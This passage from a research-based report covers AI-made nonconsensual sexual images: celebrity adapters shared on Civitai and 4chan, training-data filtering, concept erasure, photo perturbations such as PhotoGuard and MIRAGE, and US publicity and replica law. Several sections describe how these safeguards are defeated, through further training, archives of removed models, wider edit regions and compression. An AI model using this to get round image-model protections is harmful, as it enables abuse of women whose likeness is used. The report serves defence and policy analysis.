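W is one of the model's original matrices, B and A are thin matrices that hold what the training added, and W′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product is the same size as W, so the two can be added. The file only has to store B and A, which together contain 131,072 numbers, 128 times fewer than W.

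The rank limits how many independent changes the adapter can make to the matrix. A low rank is enough for one face because the original model can already draw faces. The adapter doesn't work without that model, which supplies the body, the lighting and the room. Whether the original model learned to draw nudity therefore matters even if the adapter's maker used only ordinary photographs.

### Whose faces people share

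Three studies have counted these files in public places:

| Study | Place and period | Files | People depicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai, a model-sharing site, November 2022 to December 2024 | 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" | 96% women in a hand-labelled set of 2,083 from Civitai and Hugging Face |
| Medeiros and colleagues | One 4chan board, June to November 2025 | 156 adapters linked from guides | 141 celebrities, all women |
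| Cui and colleagues | Another 4chan board, January to March 2026 | 864 adapters for sexual images | 492 celebrities, nearly all women |

Users had downloaded the Civitai models 14.9 million times. That figure doesn't measure how many abusive pictures they made, and some presumably wanted harmless pictures of a film star. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude". These tags probably understate how many models were meant for sexual pictures, because Civitai banned such pictures of real people and explicit tags would have attracted attention. "Celebrity" was a loose term. More than 1,000 of the models had tags referring to Instagram, and one woman depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

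The 4chan studies suggest that these files are mainly a danger to famous women. Most of the images that Cui and colleagues collected showed people who were not celebrities, but almost all the adapters that users shared were of celebrities. An adapter requires several photographs of a person, which are easiest to collect for an actress, while other methods need only one. The researchers also used software to identify which model made each fully generated scene. SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model for which many celebrity adapters exist, accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity scenes and 18.2% of the others.

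Some people make adapters of women they know but have little reason to publish them, so outsiders can't count these files. Medeiros and colleagues report that a 4chan user claimed to have made an adapter of every girl he knew.

Requests show more directly whom users want to see. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests in 41 days, three quarters of them for people who were not celebrities, and matched 22.6% to an image. This figure can't be compared with the seemingly much lower response rate in the other 4chan study, because Cui's team used face recognition to look for the same person anywhere in the thread, while Medeiros's team analysed only text and counted direct replies, on a different board.

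A few producers had a lot of influence. Sixty-one users with persistent names posted about a fifth of all the items, and one of them posted 780. One producer accepted only requests for images of people the requester knew in real life. Others favoured requests that gave the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, so a victim's name may appear beside the picture.

People who make these images also teach others how. Medeiros and colleagues saw 71 named users start posting images after first taking part in other ways, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who gave technical help. This doesn't prove that the help led them to start posting, since people who want to learn will naturally talk to those who teach, but it suggests that moderators should look at the tutorials as well as the pictures.

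### How Civitai came to ban real people

Until 2025, Civitai's rules forbade sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly forbid models that could make them. An uploader could stay within the rules by advertising such a model with a picture of the person fully clothed. Hugging Face, a larger and more general site for sharing models, had a stricter rule against publishing content without the consent of the people in it, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models of real people there.

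Payment companies caused the change at Civitai. Under pressure from them, the site first stopped letting creators earn money from real people's likenesses and made such content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It then lost its card processor anyway and told users that card payments would pause on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

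Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, famous or private, even if the content was innocent. The ban included fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Civitai wrote that it had to finish the change that week to continue talks with specialist payment partners. It also cited the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed the same week, and the European Union's AI Act. The new laws may have contributed, but the payment talks better explain the deadline and why the ban went well beyond intimate images.

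404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of such images, at least for a time. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how another model-sharing site soon restricted celebrity and pornographic models, again because of payment companies. But users had saved copies of the banned models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

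Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of adapters and other tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August, and suggest that the ban may have moved some of the sharing there. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show what was normal before it. One July post suggests otherwise. Its author complained that people now had to make new celebrity adapters privately, and that he couldn't find the adapters he wanted for two women.

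By early 2026, banned models were available from an archive of models removed from other sites. Of the models for sexual images that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan, 98.7% came through this archive. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, but all could still be downloaded. The researchers conclude that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before publication.

Civitai had already done this for another kind of content, reporting that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. Hosts could also ban the most active uploaders, since one person had posted 975 of the celebrity models. Private people are harder to protect in this way. A reviewer can recognise an actress's name in a title, but an adapter trained on an unknown woman's face can have any name. Requiring proof of consent for every realistic face would solve that problem,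 and Civitai said in its announcement that it was working on standards for such proof.

This evidence shows that after the ban, the files were harder for casual users to find but still available to people who knew where to look, but not whether people made fewer abusive images.

### Leaving nudity out of the training data

Stability AI provided something close to a natural experiment. It trained the first Stable Diffusion models on web pictures that included pornography. In November 2022 it released version 2.0, trained on data filtered to remove adult content, and many users complained. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company went back to training on sexual images with SDXL in July 2023, although its technical report doesn't say. They then searched Civitai for sexual content connected with each generation:

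| Model | Sexual content in the training data | Results for three sexual search terms | Adapted models tagged as sexual | Sexual models per non-sexual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Included | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | Apparently included | 300,000 or more | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 sexual models to 186 exaggerates the filter's effect on sexual use in particular, because people hardly adapted version 2.x for anything. The ratios imply that it had about 930 non-sexual models, compared with roughly 76,000 for 1.x. Relative to other uses, sexual use fell by a little over half. Some users did abandon version 2.x because of the filter. Others complained that it was bad at celebrities and artists' styles, and the researchers acknowledge that changes in the model's design may have contributed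 to the fall.

The count also covers all sexual content, including pictures of invented people, and users who disliked version 2.0 could keep using the older one. So the comparison is good evidence that filtering makes a model less attractive for making sexual images, but we can infer little from it about how much abuse the filtering prevented.

A filter also has to be thorough. Alibaba reported screening all the training data of Wan, its open video model, for sexual content, but Wan still produced 66.5% of the videos in the study by Cui and colleagues. Alibaba hasn't explained how its filter worked, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter missed too much or users undid its effect with further training.

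### Leaving children out

A model can produce sexual images of children even if known abuse images are removed from its training data, because it can combine things it has learned separately. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend that developers keep pictures of children out of any training data that contains adult sexual content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*.

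The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding children in pictures and captions. The best method found 94% of the children, which would still leave millions undetected in a collection of billions of pictures. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch, with and without the filter. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the models on a harmless substitute for abuse material, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to judge whether each picture showed one. With the filtered models, a user needed at most 12 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting such a picture, though the children looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models.

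Further training removed most of the remaining protection, so that a user needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model. When the researchers adapted the models to particular children, the filter made no significant difference to how recognisable those children were. This result matters most for the files described above, because adapting a model to one person restores what the filter removed.

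Even a perfect filter that removed every picture of a person from a model's training data couldn't stop someone from later training the model on that person's face. To simulate such a filter, researchers took a Stable Diffusion model trained before November 2022 and tried to generate a Pokémon character that first appeared that month, so the model had never been trained on pictures of it. No description produced the character. After the model was trained further on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses.

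Filtering also made one model worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most playground pictures in its data had contained children.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data give closed models limited protection and open-weight models none. Kamachee and colleagues accept that further training can restore what a filter removed, but still regard filtering as a substantial barrier. The two teams differ mainly over whom to plan for. Creţu's team considers what a determined person can do, while Kamachee's team points out that many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little skill, who may give up if the first model they download doesn't work. Both can be right, but once a skilled person shares an adapted model, unskilled people can use it without retraining anything. The value of a filter therefore depends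 partly on what hosting sites allow.

### Erasing a subject from a finished model

Concept erasure starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted subject. The method that Gandikota and colleagues published in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) became a standard reference. A diffusion model makes a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise in it and removing some. The method retrains a copy of the model so that, when the text mentions the unwanted subject, its noise estimate matches this target:

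ε_old(x, t) − η [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

Here *x* is the noisy picture, *t* is the step in the process, and *c* is the text that names the subject, such as "nudity". The original model estimates the noise as ε_old(x, t) without the text and ε_old(x, c, t) with it, so the difference in the square brackets is the text's effect on the estimate. Normal image generation moves in the direction of that difference. The minus sign makes the retrained model move in the opposite direction, and η sets how strongly it does so.

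If the original model estimates a single value in the picture as 5 without the word and 8 with it, the word adds 3. With η set to 1, the retrained model is trained to estimate 2, which is 5 minus 3. Training reduces the squared difference between its estimate and this target over many noisy pictures. The developer needs the subject's name and the original model, but no collection of examples.

The same approach can target a person's name. In *MACE* (2024), Lu and colleagues extended erasure to as many as 100 subjects at once and tested it on celebrities. It offers little protection to a private woman, because the original model has nothing about her to erase and an adapter would add her face. Erasing nudity protects more people, because it doesn't depend on knowing who they are.

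In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues presented erasing a subject from a model as permanent, even against users who have the model's parameters. More recent work shows that erased subjects can often be recovered. Kamachee and colleagues, reviewing studies up to 2026, call most current methods brittle but still useful as a barrier, and say they only slightly reduce the model's ability to make other pictures.

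Researchers are now trying to make erasure last. A 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training on sexual images, while still letting the model learn from harmless ones. This is progress, but it falls far short of the standard Creţu and colleagues propose for open-weight models, which is that undoing a protection should take about as much effort as training a model from scratch. Most of this research concerns still images. The methods can also be applied to video models, but developers of the popular open video models don't report using them.

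### The case for and against open release

Open models have considerable benefits. Artists and small companies can adapt them without asking permission, which keeps a few large firms from deciding what images everyone else may make. Open models also make safety research possible. Creţu's team could run its tests only because the design of Stable Diffusion and large sets of captioned pictures were public. Closed services such as Grok and ChatGPT are harder for outsiders to study.

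Closed models can be unsafe too, as Grok was. But a company can fix a closed model quickly, while people can keep using old copies of an open one with its weaknesses intact. Cui's team attributed about 42% of the fully generated scenes on 4chan in early 2026 to Stable Diffusion models, a family first released in 2022.

Defenders of open release can reply that restraint is pointless because capable models without safeguards already exist. On this view, a developer that restricts its next model inconveniences honest users without stopping abuse. Kamachee and colleagues respond by comparing the problem to online piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though pirated films never disappeared.

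Flux, an open image model, was released in August 2024. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December, when 44.3% of all new Flux adapters on the site depicted real people. Stable Diffusion had already been available for two years when Flux came out. If older models had been good enough, a new one should not have made much difference. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the rise, but it suggests that what developers put into their next release still matters.

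The objection from free expression is harder to answer, because a model needs nearly the same abilities to draw a consenting or invented adult as to draw a woman who never agreed. Filtering or erasing nudity therefore prevents nude images of all of them. Stability AI tried to restrict sexual use by contract instead. Its policy prohibited sexually explicit output from 31 July 2025, and Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that Civitai was withdrawing the company's core models from its online generator. A contract can influence a business that wants to keep its suppliers, but it doesn't prevent someone from making such images with a copy on their own computer.

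Kamachee and colleagues want developers to filter, test and release in stages, and don't propose banning open models. They accept that staged release may burden academics and small firms more than large firms. Their position seems better than a ban, because the most useful precautions don't require keeping the model closed. Few laws push developers to take such precautions. One exception is an Arkansas act of April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards" in place. For an open-weight model, a court would have to look mainly at what the developer did before release.

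## Altering photographs so that AI cannot edit them

Adding a nearly invisible protective perturbation to a photograph before posting it is the one technical defence that the person in it can use alone against someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

### How the change works

The best-known method is PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, developed at MIT. Many image models don't edit a photograph directly. A part called the encoder first compresses it into a shorter list of numbers, and the rest of the model works from this code. PhotoGuard looks for a small change to the photograph that gives it a misleading code:

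minimise ‖E(x + d) − z‖², with no value in d larger than ε

Here *x* is the photograph, *d* is the change, and *E* is the encoder. The target *z* is the code of an unrelated image, such as a plain grey picture, so the expression measures how far the altered photograph's code is from *z*. The limit ε keeps the change hard to notice. Salman and colleagues set it at 16 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of that range.

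The software calculates which way to shift each pixel to bring the code closer to the target. It shifts the pixels slightly, reduces any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this a few hundred times. Random noise of the same strength had little effect on edits, so the protection comes from the pattern of the change.

Even with a misleading code, the model can still use the user's text. When the researchers asked for a wedding picture from a protected photograph of two men, the model drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws. A second version of PhotoGuard targets the finished picture rather than the code, pushing it towards grey. It disrupted edits more but needed far more computer memory.

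Later methods disrupt other parts of the process or compute the change faster. DiffusionGuard (2024) targets the earliest steps of generation and, while computing the change, varies the region it assumes will be edited. AdvPaint disrupts the model's attention, the calculations that relate parts of the picture to each other and to the text. DiffVax trains a separate network that produces the change for a new photograph in one pass rather than hundreds.

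### Why earlier tests were too optimistic

Developers tested these methods on harmless edits, such as moving a person to a hospital. Qiwei and colleagues point out that such an edit usually keeps the person and redraws the background, while nudification redraws the body. Many of the test photographs were portraits from the chest up, with little of the body to redraw. Two public test sets contained only 42 and 75 images.

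The usual way of scoring the results was also unsuitable. Researchers edited the protected and unprotected versions of a photograph, compared the two results pixel by pixel, and counted the protection as a success if they differed a lot. But two pictures can differ in colour, pose and background and still both show the person naked. When Qiwei and colleagues compared two common pixel measures with how well a defence prevented nudity, the correlations were about −0.16 and −0.18, whereas a reliable measure would have had a correlation close to −1.

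Deepfake research in general has neglected this kind of abuse. *Position* (Qiwei, Santo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 papers, most of them highly cited, on detecting or marking AI-made media. Five mentioned nonconsensual sexual images in passing, and none presented a method designed for them.

### The BodyBench results

BodyBench, the test that Qiwei and colleagues built, contains 648 pictures of fictional clothed adults. The researchers avoided real people because testing on them would have meant making the images that the defences should prevent. They generated three pictures for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings. They prepared 11 edit regions per picture, ranging from parts of the person to the person with the surroundings.

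They measured three things in each edited picture. Sexualisation combines a detector of exposed body parts with the share of skin showing. Naturalness estimates how convincing the picture looks, and recognisability compares the face with the original. The main score uses only sexualisation, which runs from 0 to 2:

defence score = 1 − sexualisation / 2

A score of 1 therefore means that the software found no nudity. The table shows the results, rounded, for protections computed for the body region:

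| Protection | Edited region exactly as assumed | Slightly wider | Wider | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Only AdvPaint protected photographs well, and only when the edited region was exactly the one the defender had assumed. AdvPaint scored 0.951 in that case, but its score fell to 0.739, 0.457 and 0.283 as the region grew. DiffVax came second for the exact region, but it covered the photographs in obvious noise.

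The top row is the baseline for the others. Without any protection, the exact region still scored 0.49, because the model often failed to produce a nude within that outline. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than this, perhaps because the model relied more on the text when it got less usable information from the photograph, as in the wedding example. AdvPaint's 0.28 for the widest region is poor, but better than the 0.11 for an unprotected photograph edited in the same way.

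The defender can't know which region an abuser will choose to edit. Common editing tools also widen the region automatically, so an abuser could defeat the protection without knowing it was there. Kamachee and colleagues argue for filtering training data on the grounds that even an imperfect barrier stops people with little skill, but that argument is weaker for altered photographs.

Three of the methods did make the person harder to recognise. With AdvPaint, for example, the similarity between the edited and original faces fell from about 0.60 to 0.09, on a scale where 1 means identical. Qiwei and colleagues give this result little weight because the abuser still has the face in the original photograph.

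The study tested only one older editing model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, though this should have favoured the defences because their developers had used the same model. The invented people all wore long sleeves and jeans, so results for real snapshots may differ. The automatic detectors sometimes misclassified noise on skin as clothing, which would make the defences look better than they were. The researchers conclude that developers need to design and test protection for this kind of abuse, not that protection is impossible.

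### Newer editing models

Many newer models edit a whole photograph from a written instruction, so the user doesn't have to select a region. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, FLUX Kontext, on 30 BodyBench pictures, trying 15 changes of clothing or scene on each. These changes are closer to the bikini edit than to the fabricated nude. Edits succeeded 81.6% of the time without protection and 81.8% with PhotoGuard, even though the researchers had recomputed PhotoGuard for this model.

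Their own method makes the model copy the photograph instead of editing it. For each part of the new picture, the model divides its attention between the instruction (*a*), the unfinished picture (*b*) and the original photograph (*r*), and these shares always add up to one:

a + b + r = 1

Some earlier defences tried to reduce *r* so that the model would use less of the photograph. But that leaves more attention for the instruction, which the model can still carry out. The new method pushes *r* towards 1 in the model's early layers, leaving almost no attention for the instruction. It cut successful edits to 5.1%. When the researchers lowered *r* in the same layers instead, changing nothing else, 80.7% of edits still succeeded. The method did less well on another model, FIBO Edit, where 56.4% of edits to the BodyBench pictures succeeded, compared with 81.8% without protection.

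*VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for PhotoGuard. After the team recomputed PhotoGuard's alterations for the newer FLUX.2, the success rate of edits within the original scene fell from 78.7% to 18.0%. The two teams used different models, pictures and judging software, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. The paper's own method, also called VETO, spreads the model's attention across the photograph so that the model can't pick out useful details. It cut the rate to 0.7% with much less visible distortion. The test included defamatory scenes, the nearest match to the humiliating scene among the example images, but no nudity.

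These results are for intact files, and ordinary processing can damage a perturbation. *DCT-Shield* (2025) reports that earlier protections typically stop working when someone saves the photograph as a JPEG, one of the most common image formats. Grebe and colleagues made a sturdier version of VETO. After they compressed and resized the protected photographs, roughly as a social network might, edits succeeded 55% as often as on unprotected ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't test their method against compression.

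All these methods need access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used an open model to compute PhotoGuard's changes to photographs, then tested the protected photographs on three commercial services. PhotoGuard stopped 7.4% of edits by OpenAI's GPT-Image, 10.8% by Google's Gemini and 2.0% by Grok.

Their alternative, MIRAGE, uses the services' safety checks. It alters a photograph so that a check is likely to classify it as sexually explicit, and the service then refuses to edit it at all. This stopped 100% of edits by GPT-Image, 88.5% by Gemini and 94.0% by Grok. The requests were harmless, such as putting a person in an office, but the results should carry over to abusive requests because the refusal doesn't depend on what the user asks for. Most of the protection survived compression and screenshots,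 though people with more technical skill could remove it.

MIRAGE's main drawback is that it depends on a check that someone running an open-weight model can leave out. The companies can also change their checks without notice, and the results for Grok shifted considerably within June 2026. A social network with a similar check might remove the owner's post as sexual content. *DiE-VL* (2026) describes a newer attempt to protect one photograph against several editing models without access to any of them.

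### Who has to protect the photographs

Even a perturbation that worked against every model would protect only the photographs that carry it. If a woman replaces the pictures on her own page with protected versions, the copies that other people have already saved remain unprotected. New models also keep appearing, and Salman and colleagues acknowledge that a perturbation may not work on them. She might then have to protect her pictures again, but an abuser can keep the old versions.

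She also doesn't control the pictures that other people take. A friend may post a wedding album, or an employer may post a staff portrait. Wyss and colleagues describe offenders who secretly photograph a clothed woman. The abuser chooses which photograph to edit, so one unprotected picture may be enough.

Altering photographs also takes considerable work. MIRAGE takes about 15 minutes per photograph on a professional graphics processor, and the copying method takes 11 to 13. At 15 minutes each, 300 photographs would take 75 hours. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues criticise existing laws for often leaving victims to discover the images themselves. Relying on perturbations would also leave women to do the work of prevention, even those who may never become targets, and people might blame victims for not altering their photographs.

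A social network could alter every photograph at upload so that users don't have to do it themselves. This would also cover pictures of them posted by friends and employers. The network would need a method that is fast, like DiffVax, but protects better and doesn't visibly spoil the pictures.

Salman and colleagues wanted the companies that develop image models to offer the protection to users and platforms, rather than leave individuals to manage alone. The companies would also train each new model so that existing perturbations still worked on it. This would keep photographs protected against new models, but only those from developers willing to cooperate. A company with a closed model could more simply refuse the edit. Users of an open-weight model might be able to remove its trained response to the perturbations through further training, as they can often restore a subject that a developer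 has erased from a model.

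## The right of publicity and the new digital replica laws

If filters and altered photographs fail to prevent an AI-generated image, the person depicted may want to sue. In the United States, one possible basis for a claim is the right of publicity, which directly protects a person's likeness. Courts developed this right mostly around famous people and advertisements, and recent statutes fill only some of the gaps for everyone else.

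### How the right developed

Around 1900, a flour company printed about 25,000 posters of Abigail Roberson, a teenager from Rochester, New York, without asking her. She sued over the humiliation, and in 1902 the state's highest court ruled four to three that she had no claim. After a public outcry, the legislature passed a law in 1903 that lets people sue if someone uses their name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. New York still applies it to living people.

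*Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953) turned this kind of protection into something a company could buy. Haelan had paid baseball players for the exclusive right to sell gum with their photographs, and accused its rival Topps of persuading some of them to sign with Topps too. Topps argued that the players had only a personal right not to have their feelings hurt, which they couldn't pass on to Haelan. A federal appeals court held that a player also has a right in the commercial value of his picture, which he can grant exclusively to one company. The court called this a "right of publicity".

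The Supreme Court has decided only one case on the right of publicity. Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball, and in 1972 a television reporter filmed his entire 15-second act at an Ohio fair against his wishes, and the station showed it on the news. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the station from liability for showing the whole act. The court compared Zacchini's interest to a patent or copyright because performers have less reason to develop an act if they can't charge for it, which gives little support to claims by people who have never performed.

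Other courts extended the right to imitations, which is important for AI because an image model generates a new picture instead of copying an existing one. After Bette Midler declined to sing in a Ford advertisement, the company's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product can be unlawful. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), the same court let the game-show host Vanna White sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig and gown beside a board like the one on her show. The advertisement used neither her name nor her face, but viewers could tell that the robot represented her.

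After *White*, almost any reminder of a celebrity could lead to a lawsuit. California's supreme court set a limit in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), a case about T-shirts with a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court applied a *transformative use* test, asking whether the artist had used the likeness as raw material for something new or had made it "the very sum and substance" of the work. Saderup lost because his drawing was a skilled but conventional portrait, though the court suggested that Andy Warhol's celebrity portraits might pass. In 2013, a federal appeals court applied the test to a video game that realistically showed college athletes playing their usual sport, and ruled against the game company.

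The transformative use test works badly for abusive pictures because it measures what the artist added and ignores the harm to the person depicted. Someone who invents a humiliating scene may have a better argument for transformation than someone who draws a faithful portrait. Courts could still reject that argument on the ground that a realistic fake depends on viewers taking it for the actual person.

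### Elements and the three example images

The details vary by state, but a typical claim has the four elements in California's court-made version of the right:

| What the claimant must prove | A private woman | A film star |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant used her identity | Usually easy if people can recognise her | Easy, sometimes even without her face |
| The defendant gained an advantage from it, usually commercial | Often impossible if the motive was spite or curiosity | Easier, since her face helps to sell things |
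| She did not consent | Usually easy | Usually easy, unless an old contract covers the use |
| She suffered an injury | Hard to express in money | Her usual fee provides a figure |

The right of publicity applies equally to the fabricated nude, the bikini edit and the humiliating scene, because it doesn't depend on whether a picture is sexual. A woman probably has no claim in most states if a former boyfriend posts any of them out of spite, since he isn't selling anything, but she has a good claim if a bar uses the humiliating scene in an advertisement. California's version refers to an advantage gained "commercially or otherwise", so a court there might also count the status that a man gains among his friends, though that would stretch the doctrine well beyond its usual cases.

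Private people sometimes win right of publicity claims. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal court in California let ordinary users sue over advertisements that showed their names and pictures to their friends, accepting that a friend's endorsement has commercial value. Facebook later settled for $20 million, but the users who claimed a share were due only about $15 each.

Cost is another obstacle. California's statute on advertising and merchandise sets minimum damages of $750 and makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees. A private woman could therefore spend far more on a lawyer than she could expect to win, and might have to pay the defendant's lawyer too if she lost. If she doesn't know who posted the picture, a court may let her sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from a website.

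### Defamation, false light and copyright

Other claims can fill some of these gaps. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and a realistic picture can amount to one. This claim best fits the humiliating picture of the woman drunk in the gutter, because viewers may believe it is real. But a caption saying "AI-generated" could defeat it.

*False light* covers publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone, even if it doesn't damage her reputation. It could cover the nude image, but it usually requires wide publicity, and some states, including New York, don't recognise it.

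Copyright belongs to whoever took the original photograph. If the person pictured took it herself, she can demand that websites remove edited versions. In the 2024 audit, X acted much faster on copyright complaints than on complaints about non-consensual nudity. But if a friend or employer took the photograph, they would own the copyright and she would need their help.

### Suing the developer or the host

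The obvious defendant is the person who made or posted the picture, but a company is easier to find and has more money. To win against an AI developer, the person depicted would generally have to show that the company itself used her identity. In 2023, a federal court in California refused to dismiss such a claim against NeoCortext, the developer of a face-swapping app. Kyland Young, a reality-television contestant, said that the company had used his image in free, watermarked samples to sell paid subscriptions. In 2025, a federal court in New York let voice actors continue their claims under the state's old advertising law against Lovo, a company that they accused of selling AI copies of their voices.

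These cases could help someone targeted by an undressing site. Some of these sites show blurred or watermarked previews that resemble the samples in Young's case, so a victim could argue that the site used her body to sell a picture of her. Suing the developer of an open-weight model would be much harder, because the developer never received her photograph and earned nothing from the edit.

Section 230 often protects a website that merely hosts the picture. It makes an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property", but courts disagree about whether the right of publicity counts. Whether Section 230 covers an AI system's own output is still unsettled.

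Perfect 10, an adult magazine, sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites it accused of using stolen pictures of its models. Many of the models had signed their publicity rights over to the magazine. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the appeals court for California and other western states held that Section 230's intellectual property exception covers only federal law. Publicity rights come from state law, so Section 230 blocked those claims. The court worried that websites would otherwise have to follow many different state laws.

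The appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware reached the opposite result in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera had photographed the newsreader Karen Hepp in a shop, and the picture later appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. Two of the three judges held that the exception also covers state intellectual property laws, including Pennsylvania's right of publicity, so Hepp could sue Facebook.

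*Hepp* is the better reading of the words, since Congress wrote "any law" without limiting it to federal law. But the ruling wouldn't help the woman in the example images much, because Pennsylvania's statute protects only a likeness with commercial value, which it defines as value built up through time, effort and money. Unlike a newsreader, someone with no public career probably can't meet that condition.

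### The newer state laws

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to a law that already gave every individual a property right in their name, photograph and likeness. It applies to people who knowingly publish someone's voice or likeness without permission, and to distributors of tools made mainly to produce unauthorised imitations. The law seems broad enough to cover all three example images, except that its definition of "likeness" refers to commercial purposes and so may exclude a spiteful post by a former boyfriend.

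New York and California protect mainly performers. New York's 2020 law gives the heirs of a dead performer some control over digital replicas in certain scripted works and musical performances. In December 2025 the state strengthened the requirement for the heirs' consent. California's law, in force since January 2025, forbids digital replicas of dead celebrities in films, recordings and similar works without consent, with damages of at least $10,000. For living performers, both states invalidate contracts that would let a studio replace them with a replica if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had no lawyer or union.

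None of these replica provisions helps a living woman who doesn't perform. The table compares them with the two broader proposals:

| Law or proposal | Who holds the right | What it forbids | Duration after death | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Every individual, then heirs | Unauthorised advertising or publication; tools made mainly for unauthorised imitation | 10 years, then for as long as commercial use continues | News, commentary and satire, as far as the First Amendment protects them |
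| New York's replica law | Heirs of certain performers | Replicas in certain scripted works and musical performances | 40 years | News, satire, documentary and similar works |
| California's replica law | Heirs of people whose likeness had commercial value | Replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings | 70 years | News, satire, documentary and similar works |
| NO FAKES bill | Every individual, then heirs | Making an unauthorised replica public; tools made to imitate specific people | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | News, documentary, commentary and satire, but not for sexually explicit conduct |
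| Denmark's draft | Every individual, with protection continuing after death | Making a realistic imitation public without consent | 50 years | Satire, caricature and social criticism, unless the imitation is seriously harmful misinformation |

### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would give everyone in the United States a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The version introduced on 20 May 2026 was the bill's fourth appearance in about three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current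 term ends in early January 2027.

The text the committee sent to the full chamber of the US Congress defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation of an identifiable person. It must show the person doing something they never did, or materially change the "fundamental character" of a real performance or appearance. The nude and the humiliating scene easily meet this definition. A defendant could argue that the bikini edit changed only her clothes, though a court might well consider that a fundamental change to an ordinary photograph.

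The bill would remove several weaknesses of the older doctrine. A private woman wouldn't have to show that her likeness had commercial value or that the defendant was selling anything. From an individual who knowingly shared the images, she could recover either $5,000 for each work or her actual losses plus that person's profits, whichever was greater. A man who posted all three pictures would owe her at least $15,000. If she won, he would also have to pay her legal fees. She would have to pay his only if she lost a case she hadn't brought in good faith. If she didn't know who he was, she could ask a court clerk to order the website to identify him.

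Websites could avoid liability by removing the picture as soon as feasible after receiving a valid notice. Sites built around user uploads would also have to use a digital fingerprint to remove matching copies uploaded later. A site that made no good-faith effort to follow these rules could owe up to $750,000 per work. The bill's text classifies it as an intellectual property law for purposes of Section 230, so the disagreement between *CCBill* and *Hepp* would not affect claims under it.

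The bill covers only replicas that someone makes available to the public. A man who made the pictures and kept them to himself would not violate it, and it is unclear whether sharing them in a small private group chat would count as making them public.

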